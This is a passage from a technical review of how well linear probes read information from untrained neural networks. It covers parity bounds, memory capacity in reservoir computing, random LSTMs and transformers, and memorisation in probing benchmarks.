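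This condition is necessary, and it is sufficient except for rare combinations of coefficients. The proofs assume independent, evenly distributed inputs, a fixed number of relevant inputs, very wide networks, and training that uses each example once. A probe on random features would also partly fit $h_2$, reaching an $R^2$ of about one third after learning degree 1 and two thirds after degree 2. So when $N$ is far below $d^3$, only a score well above two thirds would be strong evidence of training.

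### Parities that escape the bound

The number of parities falls again when $k$ is close to $d$. For $d = 30$, there are 435 parities of 28 bits, 30 of 29 bits and one of all 30. With 768 features, the counting bound therefore places no limit on these almost-full parities, and *Learning High-Degree Parities* shows that whether a network learns them depends on its initial weights.

Suppose each first-layer weight is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The weighted sum $w\cdot x$ then determines how many inputs differ from their weights, and the parity of that number gives the parity of all the inputs, up to a sign that depends only on the weights. A ReLU unit captures a small part of this information, and a readout can add up the contributions of many units. For 30 bits, giving each unit a coefficient equal to the product of its weights gives about 70% accuracy with 768 units and 97% with 10,000. The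 theorem guarantees perfect accuracy with on the order of $d^4$ ReLU units. Only the output weights are trained, so the theorem applies directly to a probe on an untrained network.

Normally distributed weights destroy the effect, because the count can no longer be read from the weighted sum. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues proved that two-layer ReLU networks that start from such weights stay exponentially close to chance even when gradient descent trains all their layers. The proof applies to noisy gradients and a simple loss that rewards correlation with the label. In experiments with 50 inputs and four-layer networks, some learning survived when the researchers added a little normally distributed noise to the $\pm1$ weights, but not when they added more. Drawing the weights from $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $2$ also prevented learning. The exception therefore matters little for networks such as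 GPT-2, whose initial weights are normally distributed.

Redundant inputs weaken the bound because they leave fewer different products, as with the copied coordinates in the previous section. Six copies of each of five bits give only 32 different products, and a probe with 768 features may be able to read all of them. A "parity of six bits" could even be a constant, since pairs of copies cancel. Partly redundant data sets, such as Daniely and Malach's, weaken the bound less. Kamath and colleagues' version of the bound accounts for redundancy through the correlations between the targets on the actual inputs, which an experimenter can measure before choosing a test.

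Other labels only look complex. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, probed networks for the nesting depth of brackets. Depth equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so it can be computed by summing one value per token, without a stack to record which brackets are still open. In small trained transformers, the probe was more than 99% accurate after the first of four layers. Untrained attention also averages token vectors, so a good score on an untrained network would not be surprising.

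Carrying in addition is another example. Jiang had expected carries in base 4 to become readable only late in a network, but a probe that saw only the current column of digits reached 87.6% accuracy. This is close to the 87.5% expected for random digits. The two digits in a column determine the carry unless they add up to 3, which happens a quarter of the time, and then a guess is right half the time.

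### Hard parities as a test of training

Where the bound applies, random features alone are very unlikely to produce a high probe score. Suppose a probe with 768 features reaches an $R^2$ of 0.9 on a parity of 6 out of 30 independent bits. The probability that a fully connected random network would allow this is at most 0.14%, so training almost certainly added information about that parity. This inference holds only if the researcher chose the parity before looking at any scores and the test inputs are nearly independent. A low score does not show that training added nothing, since the network may hold the parity in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

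Jiang's experiments included running parity, where the label at each position of a 40-bit string is the parity of all the bits so far. The networks trained on this task were four-layer transformers, two versions of Mamba (a newer type of recurrent network), and two older recurrent types, the LSTM and the GRU. Probes on the last layer averaged at least 99.8% accuracy for every type. Probes on the first layer's output averaged only about 55% for every type except the GRU. A probe would score 55% if it read the first four positions perfectly and guessed the other 36. Probes on two language models with 1.4 billion parameters, which had not been trained on the task, peaked at 55% and 56%.

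Jiang ran a control with shuffled labels, which scored 50%, but did not test an untrained network. That test matters because the counting bound does not cover this target. At position 20, the label is the parity of all 20 bits the network has seen, so there is only one target to count. The best substitute is a record of one Mamba network during training, in which the accuracy of the probe on the last layer rose from below 60% to above 99% within about 1,500 steps. Training therefore very likely made the parity readable in that network.

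The bound would matter with a small change to the task, making the label at position 20 the parity of 10 randomly chosen earlier bits. There would then be 184,756 possible targets, and the 128 features of these networks could explain at most 0.07% of the variance on average.

Another of Jiang's experiments removed simple shortcuts by probing for the type of the most recent bracket still open on test cases where neither the bracket counts nor the last four tokens gave any information about it. The probe reached 96% in the third layer of transformers trained to predict this type, but 54% in transformers trained on the same strings to predict nesting depth. The depth-trained transformers control for the inputs and architecture, as an untrained network would, and also for the general effects of training. However, the difference did not reappear in models with 1.4 billion parameters.

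## Memory in random recurrent networks

The running parities and open brackets in Jiang's experiments depend on inputs from many steps back, so a probe can find them only if the network retains information about those inputs. A recurrent network stores this information in its state, a list of activations that it updates with each new input. The state reflects recent inputs even when all the weights are random. Reservoir computing, a field that began around 2001, studies how much information about those inputs a linear readout can recover.

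### Echo state networks and liquid state machines

The field has two independent origins. *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks* (Jaeger, 2001) introduced the echo state network. Maass, Natschläger and Markram published the liquid state machine in 2002, using model neurons that communicate in brief pulses, as neurons in the brain do. Both designs leave a random recurrent network, the reservoir, untrained and fit only a readout. In an echo state network the readout is linear, so it is a probe.

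If $s_t$ is the input at time $t$ and $h_t$ is the list of $N$ activations, the state update is

$$h_t=\phi(Wh_{t-1}+us_t+b),$$

where the recurrent weights $W$, the input weights $u$ and the biases $b$ are random and fixed, and $\phi$ is a nonlinearity such as tanh.

A readout can use the state only if the state depends on the inputs and not on how the network started. The fading-memory condition requires that enough recent inputs determine the state to any desired accuracy. One can test this by running two copies of the network on the same inputs from different starting states. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so each update multiplies the distance between the copies by at most the spectral norm of $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If the norm is 0.9, the distance shrinks by a factor of at least 37,000 in 100 steps.

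Practitioners usually control the spectral radius instead, which is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of $W$ and sets the long-run rate of growth or decay. A linear network has fading memory exactly when its spectral radius is below 1. For tanh networks, the same condition is a rule of thumb that usually works. The norm test is stricter, because a large matrix of independent random weights has a norm about twice its spectral radius.

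### Memory capacity and its bound

In 2002 Jaeger proposed measuring memory by training a linear readout to reproduce past inputs. Let the inputs be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $M_\tau$ be the best $R^2$ that a linear probe on $h_t$ can reach for the input $\tau$ steps earlier, given unlimited examples. The memory capacity $M$ is the sum of $M_\tau$ over all delays.

The capacity cannot exceed $N$, for the same reason that $N$ features cannot represent many parities. Inputs at different times are independent, so they are orthogonal targets and the counting bound applies to them. If $e_1,\dots,e_r$ are again perpendicular functions with mean square 1 that span the activations, then

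$$M=\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}M_\tau=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\langle s_{t-\tau},e_j\rangle^2\le r\le N.$$

The bound holds for any nonlinearity and any weights, trained or random, but it requires independent inputs. If the input changed only once in a thousand steps, a single unit that copied it would score well at hundreds of delays.

Linear networks reach the bound, as Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2023), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, show in a few lines. Without biases, the state is $h_t=\sum_\tau W^\tau u\,s_{t-\tau}$. Its covariance matrix is $\Gamma=\sum_\tau W^\tau u\,(W^\tau u)^\top$, and the best readout for delay $\tau$ scores $M_\tau=(W^\tau u)^\top\Gamma^{-1}W^\tau u$. Adding up the scores gives

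$$M=\operatorname{tr}\Big(\Gamma^{-1}\sum_{\tau}W^\tau u\,(W^\tau u)^\top\Big)=\operatorname{tr}(\Gamma^{-1}\Gamma)=N.$$

Apart from fading memory, the only requirement is that $\Gamma$ be invertible. This holds with probability 1 when the entries of $W$ and $u$ are drawn independently from continuous distributions.

### A 100-unit example

The simplest network with full capacity is a delay line, in which each unit passes its value to the next. With 100 units, the state is a list of the last 100 inputs, so $M_\tau$ is 1 for delays 0 to 99 and 0 afterwards. A random orthogonal network rotates and slightly shrinks the whole state at every step, so each input is spread over all the units. A generic random network has independent, normally distributed weights. Without noise, all three have a capacity of exactly 100.

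They differ once noise enters. White, Lee and Sompolinsky, in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, added independent noise of variance $\varepsilon$ to every unit at every step, with input weights of total length 1. For a delay line that does not shrink its signal, their formula becomes

$$M_\tau=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon(\tau+1)},\qquad \tau<N.$$

They also derived an approximation for random orthogonal networks. The table shows the results of both formulas for 100 units. The orthogonal network shrinks its state by 5% per step.

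| Noise variance $\varepsilon$ | Capacity, delay line | Capacity, random orthogonal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 99.5 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 95 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 22 |

In the delay line, an input leaves the network after 100 steps, along with its accumulated noise. Nothing leaves the orthogonal network, so it has to shrink old inputs to make room for new ones, and fresh noise then obscures them. In a simulated orthogonal network of 400 units with $\varepsilon=0.0001$, capacity peaked when the state's squared length shrank by 2% per step. With less shrinkage, very old inputs interfered with recent ones. Removing one unit from the delay line cuts off everything behind it, but removing one from the orthogonal network does little harm if the experimenter refits the readout.

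The capacity of generic random networks is much harder to use. White and colleagues found in simulations that the number of inputs such a network can recall does not grow in proportion to its size. This is because each past input needs its own direction in the state, but successive directions $W^\tau u$ become nearly linearly dependent on the earlier ones. *Memory of recurrent networks* gives an empirical rule that the size of the new part of $W^\tau u$ is roughly the product of the $\tau$ largest eigenvalues. With a spectral radius of 0.9 and 100 units, the new part of the last direction is about $3\times10^{-5}$ for an orthogonal network but only $3\times10^{-25}$ for a generic one. A readout would need extremely large weights to use the latter.

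Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008) approached noise through Fisher information, which measures how far a small change in an old input moves the state compared with the spread caused by noise. With noise of variance 1, the Fisher memory at delay $\tau$ is

$$F_\tau=(W^\tau u)^\top R^{-1}W^\tau u,\qquad R=\sum_{j}W^j(W^j)^\top.$$

For an orthogonal network, the values add up to exactly 1 over all delays, however many units it has. For the 100-unit delay line, they are $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13,\dots$ and add up to 5.2. A chain that doubles the signal's variance at each step reaches 51, because amplification keeps the old signal large relative to the noise added later. But by the last unit the signal's amplitude has grown by a factor of about 800 trillion, which no real unit could pass on. Ganguli and colleagues showed that saturating units limit this kind of memory to the order of $\sqrt N$,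 or about 10 for 100 units.

### Why published capacities disagreed

Many studies reported memory capacities that contradict the theorem for linear networks, and some recommended particular designs because their capacity seemed higher. Ballarin and colleagues traced the discrepancies to numerical errors that made some estimates too high and others too low.

Finite samples cause overestimates of $M_\tau$. With $T$ time steps, chance correlations between an old input and the $N$ activations give an estimate of about $N/(T-\tau)$ even when the true $M_\tau$ is zero. For 100 units and delays up to 500, these errors add about 5 to the total with 10,000 time steps and about 69 with 1,000. Scoring the probe on held-out time steps removes this inflation.

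Inverting $\Gamma$ numerically causes underestimates because ordinary computer arithmetic, with a relative precision of about $2\times10^{-16}$, treats the smallest directions of a generic network as zero. Sparse or ring-shaped networks can then appear to have more memory only because their matrices are easier to invert. Ballarin and colleagues also proved that the input weights have no effect on any $M_\tau$ in a linear network, as long as $\Gamma$ is invertible. They used this result to build an estimator that averages over many random choices of $u$ without inverting $\Gamma$. It recovered the full capacity in networks of 100 units.

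This settles the theoretical question, but the lower figures still matter in practice. A probe has the same limited precision and usually a ridge penalty, so it cannot use directions of size $10^{-25}$ either. For probing, the useful capacity is the one at the actual noise level, precision and penalty.

In nonlinear networks, memory capacity also depends on the scale of the input. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory Capacity of Nonlinear Recurrent Networks*, fed random inputs of $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ to networks whose units are linear near zero and constant beyond a certain size. If $\sigma$ is small enough, the network is linear and its capacity is $N$. If $\sigma$ is large enough, every unit saturates, the state encodes only the sign of the latest input, and the capacity is 1. In simulations with 30 units, capacity fell to 1 for all three kinds of random matrix as the inputs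 grew. The paper concludes that memory capacity is no use for ranking architectures. The measure can still describe one network on one kind of input, which is how a probing experiment would use it. An untrained control should therefore receive inputs at the scale the network would normally get at initialization.

Memory capacity also depends on how many units the probe reads. *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity* (2025) relates how capacity grows with this number to the correlations between units. If two units carry nearly the same signal, reading the second adds little.

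### Remembering inputs and computing with them

A network that only stored its inputs would leave all nonlinear computation to the readout. In 2012 Dambre and three colleagues extended memory capacity to nonlinear functions of past inputs, such as the product $s_{t-2}s_{t-3}$. For inputs distributed uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, *Memory Capacity Analysis of Time-delay Reservoir Computing* (2024) uses the target $3s_{t-\tau}^2-1$ to measure quadratic memory. The information processing capacity is the sum of the best $R^2$ values a probe can reach on each function in a complete orthogonal set of functions of the input history.

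The proof of Jaeger's bound carries over unchanged, so this total cannot exceed $N$. It equals $N$ whenever the network has fading memory and its activations are linearly independent, because the functions in the set then account for all of each $e_j$'s mean square. Since the total is fixed, more nonlinear computation means less linear memory, much as higher learnability for some functions in kernel regression means lower learnability for others when the number of examples $n$ is fixed. The total is small compared with the number of possible targets. For example, with inputs of $\pm1$, the last seven inputs have 127 different products, counting single inputs, so 100 units cannot make all of them fully readable.

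The trade-off between linear and nonlinear capacity is visible in a single unit that computes $\tanh(g(s_1+s_2+s_3))$ from three inputs of $\pm1$. Its output is always a multiple of $s_1+s_2+s_3$ plus a multiple of $s_1s_2s_3$. The triple product accounts for 0.013% of the unit's variance at $g=0.1$, 15% at $g=1$, and 25% for very large $g$. The unit's total capacity is 1, so its linear capacity falls from almost 1 to 0.85 and then to 0.75.

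Dambre and colleagues found such a trade-off in simulations of a 50-unit echo state network, a simple chaotic equation and a pair of reacting chemicals. One way to divide the total is to combine linear units, which only store inputs, with nonlinear units, which mix them.

### Performance near the edge of chaos

A common claim is that reservoirs work best at the edge of chaos, the boundary between ordered and chaotic dynamics. Each time step acts like a layer of a deep network, so differences between input histories die out quickly in the ordered phase, while in the chaotic phase tiny differences in the starting state grow and destroy fading memory. The boundary therefore seems to offer the longest reliable memory. For example, Kanamaru, Hensch and Aihara reported in 2023 that memory capacity in balanced networks of excitatory and inhibitory cortical neurons is largest near this boundary.

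Memory is not always best near the stability boundary. A noiseless linear network has capacity $N$ at any spectral radius below 1, provided that $\Gamma$ is invertible. The delay line has the best memory in the table, even though its eigenvalues are all zero, as far from the boundary as possible. With noise, the orthogonal networks do best at a spectral radius some way below 1. The boundary also depends on the input, since strong inputs saturate tanh units and can stabilise a network that would be chaotic without input.

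The best setting also depends on the task. *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) treats the change from linear to nonlinear processing as distinct from the change from order to chaos, and describes the best balance as still debated. Work on quantum reservoirs, in which a quantum system replaces the random network and measurements replace the activations, supports this distinction. In *The ebbs and flows of quantum learning and sensing* (2026), linear memory was generally best when the parts of the system interacted weakly, while nonlinear capacities peaked at intermediate interaction strengths.

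*Memory-Nonlinearity Trade-off across Quantum Reservoir Computing Frameworks* (2026) compared four kinds of quantum reservoir, only one of which relied on the edge of chaos. In all four, nonlinear capacity at first rose as memory fell, and total capacity was higher over a range of settings than a simple trade-off would allow. This is consistent with the bound, because the total is fixed at its maximum only when all the features are linearly independent and memory fades. Otherwise, better settings can raise the total towards that maximum.

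### Earlier words in untrained LSTMs

For language, the theory predicts that a probe on an untrained recurrent network can recover both the current word and earlier ones, with lower accuracy for words further back. Each word is a vector, so storing it takes more of the network's memory than storing a single number. If the words were independent and each varied in $D$ directions, $N$ units could hold at most $N/D$ of them completely. A probe may still identify more words than this, because picking a word from a limited list takes much less information than reconstructing its whole vector, and real words are partly predictable from their neighbours.

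Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested this on LSTMs. They fitted classifiers to predict, from the LSTM's state at one word, which word stood a given number of positions away. The candidates were about 1,000 words of medium frequency in newspaper text. The untrained LSTMs did better than every trained one. The first layer was best for immediate neighbours, and the second was usually best for more distant words. The classifiers had a hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, so the bound on linear readouts does not apply to them directly.

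The way the untrained networks were set up favours memory. Zhang and Bowman drew all weights evenly from between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ and set the biases to zero. With word vectors of 500 numbers from the same range, a typical weighted sum of the inputs is only about 0.08. The LSTM's gates, which multiply signals by a number between 0 and 1, then stay close to one half, and the whole network is nearly linear. In this approximation the internal memory of one 500-unit direction follows

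$$c_t\approx(0.5I+0.25W)\,c_{t-1}+0.5\,Ux_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the word vector, $U$ contains the input weights and $I$ is the identity matrix. The spectral radius of the matrix in brackets is about 0.82. A word five steps back still contributes about a fifth as strongly as the current one.

Zhang and Bowman also predicted each word's part of speech, from 45 tags, and its supertag, which describes how the word combines with the words around it and has 1,327 values. The table gives percent accuracy for the first layer of the better of two untrained networks, and for the best layer of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The baseline assigns each word its most frequent tag.

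| Label and share of labelled data | Baseline | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the training data, the untrained network beats the baseline by nearly 14 points on supertags, so the classifier must be using context. Zhang and Bowman attribute this to the classifier recovering the neighbouring words and memorising which tags go with which combinations. This fits the drop with less data, because most combinations in the test sentences are then new. With 1% of the data, the untrained first layer is worse on part of speech than the random word vectors below it, which reach about 79%, because the neighbouring words act mainly as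 noise when there are so few examples.

Training thus improved tag prediction but made neighbouring words harder to recover, so the trained networks' advantage on tags cannot come from better access to those words. Limited capacity would explain this pattern if training shifted some of it from word identity to grammar, but the experiment did not measure total capacity. Comparing networks at a single sample size can also mislead, since the gap on part of speech is 3 points with all the data and 20 with 1% of it.

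### Random sentence encoders

*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) tested how much training adds to sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector. It compared three random encoders with two trained ones, InferSent and SkipThought. InferSent was trained on labelled sentence pairs to predict whether one sentence follows from another. SkipThought was trained for about a month to predict neighbouring sentences. One random encoder multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results, which discards word order. The other two were a random LSTM and an echo state network. All three random encoders used pretrained word vectors, so only the step from words to sentences was random.

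On ten classification and similarity tasks, the best random encoder averaged 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which used older word vectors. Most of the performance therefore came from the word vectors. The table gives accuracies in percent on a second set of tasks, which separates word content from word order.

| Task | Random, no order | Random LSTM | Echo state | InferSent | SkipThought |
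|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 97.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Sentence length, six ranges | 64.4 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| Two adjacent words swapped | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Two clauses swapped | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

Without recurrence, a random encoder detects swapped words no better than chance. Adding random recurrence raises accuracy to as much as 62.9%, which is higher than InferSent's. All three random encoders use the same word vectors, so this information about order must come from the untrained dynamics. The echo state network may outperform the random LSTM partly because it has more adjustable settings, which Wieting and Kiela tuned on the classification tasks. SkipThought does better still on both swapping tasks, which suggests that training can make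 order easier to decode, though its different word vectors may also contribute.

### State-space models and attention

State-space models, such as Mamba, also carry a state from one token to the next. If the update is linear with fixed weights, the theorem for linear networks applies. This includes the common design in which $W$ is diagonal, as long as the diagonal entries all differ and every unit receives input. Each unit then holds a weighted sum of past inputs, with weights that decay at that unit's own rate. Sums with similar decay rates are nearly identical, so the usable capacity can again be far below $N$. Mamba computes some of its update weights from the current input, which makes the update nonlinear. Jaeger's upper bound still holds for independent inputs, but the network isn't guaranteed to reach it. The $N$ in the bound is the number of activations the probe reads, which may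 differ from the size of the internal state.

A transformer has no recurrent state. Its attention layers read all the earlier tokens at once, so an old input is not repeatedly multiplied by $W$, and neither the spectral radius nor fading memory describes what remains of it. The upper bound of $N$ still limits what a probe can read at one position. Random attention averages over many tokens, so the trace of one distant token weakens mainly with the length of the text, not with the number of steps since the token appeared. An untrained LSTM, by contrast, should favour recent words. In an untrained transformer with a single attention layer and no position information, the activations at the last word do not depend on the order of the earlier words. Further layers can make some of the order readable if each position reads only itself and the tokens before it, because each earlier position then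 averages over a different stretch of the text.

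## Measured probe accuracy on untrained networks

An untrained transformer keeps enough information about word order for a probe to use. He et al. probed Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096 activations per layer, before its first training step. One of their prompts asked which of two numbers, such as 64 or 84, is greater, and the label was whether the answer came first or second. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the words without their order gave no clue to the label. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt still reached an accuracy of 0.86.

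| Label | Items | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater of two numbers | 2,000 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Smaller of two numbers | 2,000 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Whether "x is greater than y" is true | 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Which of two people receives an object | 2,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Singular or plural subject, eight fixed phrases | 320 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Singular or plural subject, varied phrases | 2,000 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
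| Singular or plural subject, relative clause | 1,200 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

He and colleagues attribute the three scores for numbers to memorisation of each number's value, as described in the first section. The theory supports this and roughly predicts the scores. A probe that could read only one of the two numbers would reach about 75% by guessing that any number in the upper half of the range is the larger. The measured scores are higher, so the probe must have used both numbers.

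Now suppose the activations encode both numbers and their order perfectly. The probe learns 98 values, one for each number from 2 to 99, and predicts the label from the difference between the values for the two numbers in a pair. These differences have the right sign for every pair, but they can capture at most two thirds of the label's variance, and the remaining third acts as noise. If the probe trains on 800 of the 1,000 pairs, the learning-curve formula gives an $R^2$ of about 0.62 and an accuracy of about 92%. The measured accuracy of 86% to 89% is slightly lower, as expected if random attention blurs the order of the numbers.

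Probe accuracy on the untrained network should fall to 50% if the test uses numbers absent from the probe's training data, rather than just new pairs of the same numbers, because a new number's random vector is unrelated to its size.

Names may work in the same way. These prompts introduce two people, mention that one of them waited, and end as the other gives that person an object. The label is whether the recipient was introduced first or second. If the prompts always introduced a given pair in the same order, the probe could learn a rank for each of the 22 names, and the same calculation gives an accuracy of about 94%. If the order varied, the probe would have to detect that two names match, which is harder with random attention.

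When testing whether a probe could predict the number of the subject, He and colleagues kept the singular and plural forms of each noun on the same side of the train-test split, so the probe had never seen the subjects it was tested on. Probes on untrained networks scored within ten points of chance on sentences without relative clauses and 73% on sentences with them. Memorising the six verbs can't fully explain the higher score. It could help with "The author that admires the senators", where "admires" shows that the subject is singular, but the score was the same for "The author that the senators admire", where the verb agrees with the other noun.

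### Memorised words in older language benchmarks

The control tasks in the first section, which give each word a random label, come from a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang. A selective probe does well on the real task and badly on the control task, and Hewitt and Liang found that simpler probes are more selective. Cover's theorem suggests that this is because a linear probe on 768 features can memorise random labels for only about 1,536 words, far fewer than a large corpus contains. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units has about 786,000 weights in that layer alone, so it can memorise many more.

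Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, measured how much memorisation matters in edge probing, where a probe labels a word or phrase, or the relation between two of them. They compared BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, with randomly initialised copies on 17 datasets. They then removed every test item that appeared in the training data with a single label, because the probe could have answered it from memory.

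The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a linear probe on BERT's 768 features. The scores on the full test sets are calculated from the filtered scores and the reported drops.

| Label (dataset) | Training items | Share of test items removed | Untrained / trained, full test set | Untrained / trained, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (OntoNotes) | 2,070,382 | 98% | 62 / 97 | 17 / 82 |
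| Part of speech (English Web Treebank) | 204,607 | 90% | 63 / 94 | 26 / 80 |
| Type of name (CoNLL-2003) | 203,621 | 87% | 83 / 97 | 54 / 88 |
| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 8,000 | 3% | 23 / 56 | 22 / 55 |
| Grammatical link between two words (Penn Treebank) | 1,820,225 | 68% | 66 / 69 | 63 / 64 |
| What a pronoun refers to (DPR) | 1,787 | 29% | 50 / 51 | 50 / 48 |

Earlier studies often found that probes scored nearly the same on trained and untrained encoders, and Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that bias in the datasets had obscured the difference. But most of the gaps in their results were already large before filtering. On OntoNotes, filtering widened the gap from about 34 points to 64. Filtering also exaggerates the difference, because it removes exactly the items that a memorising probe gets right.

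The choice of probe may also help explain the earlier near-ties, because a stronger probe memorises more words and so narrows the gap between trained and untrained networks. Adding a hidden layer of 1,024 units to the probe raises untrained accuracy on the full OntoNotes set from 62% to 80%, while trained accuracy stays at about 97%.

On the last two labels in the table, the trained and untrained networks score almost the same. For pronouns, both are at chance. For grammatical links, the probe's input was the average of the two words' activations, so a linear probe could only add a separate contribution from each word and could not use the relation between them. When the probe had a hidden layer, the trained network reached 87% on the filtered items and the untrained one 80%. The similar scores with the linear probe were therefore partly a result of the probe's design.

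*Contextual Embeddings* (Arora, May and colleagues, 2020) replaced the untrained network with a fixed random vector of 800 numbers for each word. Its readouts were trained neural networks, not linear probes, so the results show how well a strong classifier can do from word identity alone. On named entities, random vectors came within 9.1 points of BERT's 94.8% when both used all the training data, but BERT still scored higher when its classifier had only a sixteenth of the data. The gap was 7.7 points wider for the more ambiguous half of the words than for the less ambiguous half, and 5.0 points wider for the half that was rarer in training. Both differences would be expected if the classifier memorised words, since memorising doesn't help with ambiguous words or words it has hardly seen.

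### Semantic roles and single-word concepts

Semantic roles describe who did what to whom. They depend on how words combine, so memorising words should help a probe less. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text, with 128 to 768 activations per layer. They gave each network a question, such as "Who took a walk?", followed by a sentence, and fitted two linear functions to mark where the answer starts and ends. They measured overlap with the correct answer using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100. With frozen trained layers, F1 rose from 36.4 in the smallest network to 44.7 in the largest, compared with only 24.2 to 26.1 with random layers.

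Griffiths and Musolesi also adjusted the word vectors to the task, under both the trained and the random layers, so these were not pure probes. In a stricter test, they froze the word vectors except for the marker between question and sentence. The advantage of training then vanished in the two smaller networks and shrank to 2.7 and 3.6 points in the larger ones. Random layers scored no worse than before, at 24.4 to 28.0, while trained layers lost 12 to 13 points. Most of the original gap therefore arose because adjusting the word vectors helped the trained layers more.

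It is unclear what produces the untrained network's score. The readout might favour certain positions in the sentence, or words that often answer a "who" or "when" question. A baseline without a network would show whether the random layers contribute anything.

*The Signs Were Always There* tested a simpler kind of label, concepts such as animals or professions, on words shown one at a time. It looked for single activations whose sign separates about 50 words for a concept from the rest of the vocabulary. An activation had to reach a balanced accuracy of 0.75, a measure that gives the concept's words and all other words equal weight. In untrained copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 concepts had such an activation, and in an untrained Mistral 7B only 11 did. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 before training and 0.76 to 0.84 after. Chance accounts for most of the untrained score,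 since the best of 2,560 random signs should reach about 0.63 on 50 words.

A linear probe on the same untrained activations could seem much more successful. It combines all 2,560 activations, enough to separate a typical labelling of about 5,000 words. It could therefore pick out 50 animal words from a few thousand others without error, and then fail on animals missing from its training set. A search through single activations can memorise much less, which is probably why it found so little.

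### Molecules, proteins and photographs

Memorisation cannot explain the result for the drug-design network, because A S and colleagues fitted their probes to 80% of 32,054 molecules, or about 100 molecules for each of the 256 features. The untrained network came within 0.036 of the trained one on all eleven properties. The most likely explanation is linear pass-through. Molecular weight, for example, is a sum of one number per atom, and the network pools its activations over the atoms, so the random layers only have to preserve information about each atom. The trained network reached an $R^2$ of 0.996 on molecular size, which is nearly the same as weight, and the untrained one did slightly better.

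A S and colleagues also fitted a probe directly to simple chemical counts and a standard fingerprint that records which small substructures a molecule contains, without using a network. This probe reached 0.61 on drug-likeness, slightly above both networks, and beat the trained network on flexibility by 0.20. Drug-likeness is a nonlinear combination of other properties, so random layers should have had an advantage there if they added many useful nonlinear features.

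The comparison is imperfect because the fingerprint is not exactly the network's input. On test molecules whose core structures were absent from the training set, the fingerprint probe fell to 0.57 on drug-likeness, while the trained network stayed at 0.59. A S and colleagues used only one random draw of the untrained network and did not test it on this harder split.

In *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression can Predict Protein Function*, Lu, Lu and Moses (2021) compared networks with the raw input. They predicted properties of proteins, such as the brightness of a fluorescent protein, from the amino acid sequence. Randomly initialized copies of three protein models, with 121 to 1,024 features, often did about as well as the pretrained originals. But in two sets of tests on green fluorescent protein, linear regression on the sequence itself beat every pretrained model. The regression's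 input was a list of zeros and ones recording the amino acid at each position.

These results suggest linear pass-through with some loss of information. The models' activations were averaged over all positions in the protein, which discards much of the information about where each amino acid sits. The raw sequence did better even on proteins with five to eight mutations close enough together to interact, where random nonlinear features should have helped most because interactions are products of inputs. Architecture also mattered, since a random network that first scans short segments of the sequence did better than the others.

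On photographs, probes are more accurate on random layers than on the raw pixels. In the 2022 experiment from the first section, accuracy on random activations was about three times that on the pixels, and the probe had far too few features to memorise the photographs. Passing the pixels through the layers cannot add information that the pixels lack, although fewer and better-organised features may be easier to fit. The best explanation for the higher accuracy is random nonlinear features, helped by convolution and pooling.

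Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured pass-through directly in nine image networks. For each convolutional layer, they fitted a linear map from the layer's output back to the patch of input that produced it. The map recovered nearly all the variance in trained layers that had more filters than the patches had main directions of variation. Recovery dropped in layers with fewer filters than directions, and in the last layers of seven of the networks the map recovered only 10% to 40% of the variance.

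This matches the theory's condition for a linear layer if $d$ is replaced by the number of directions in which the inputs actually vary. Compared with random filters, trained filters increased pass-through in some architectures and reduced it in others. Because the study inverted one layer at a time and used no labels, it doesn't measure how much label information reaches the end of a network.

### Telling the three sources apart

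The three sources of a high score respond differently to changes in the experiment.

| Change | Linear pass-through | Random nonlinear features | Memorised items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the raw input instead | Same score or higher | Lower score | Similar score, if the input identifies each item |
| Widen the random layer | Gains stop at the input's effective dimension | Gains continue as more products of inputs become readable | Gains continue until the probe can separate all the items |
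| Replace the nonlinearity with a linear map | Similar score | Gain over the raw input disappears | Similar score, unless the extra dimensions were needed |
| Hold out whole words or numbers | Similar score, if new inputs resemble old ones | Similar score, if new inputs resemble old ones | Falls to chance |

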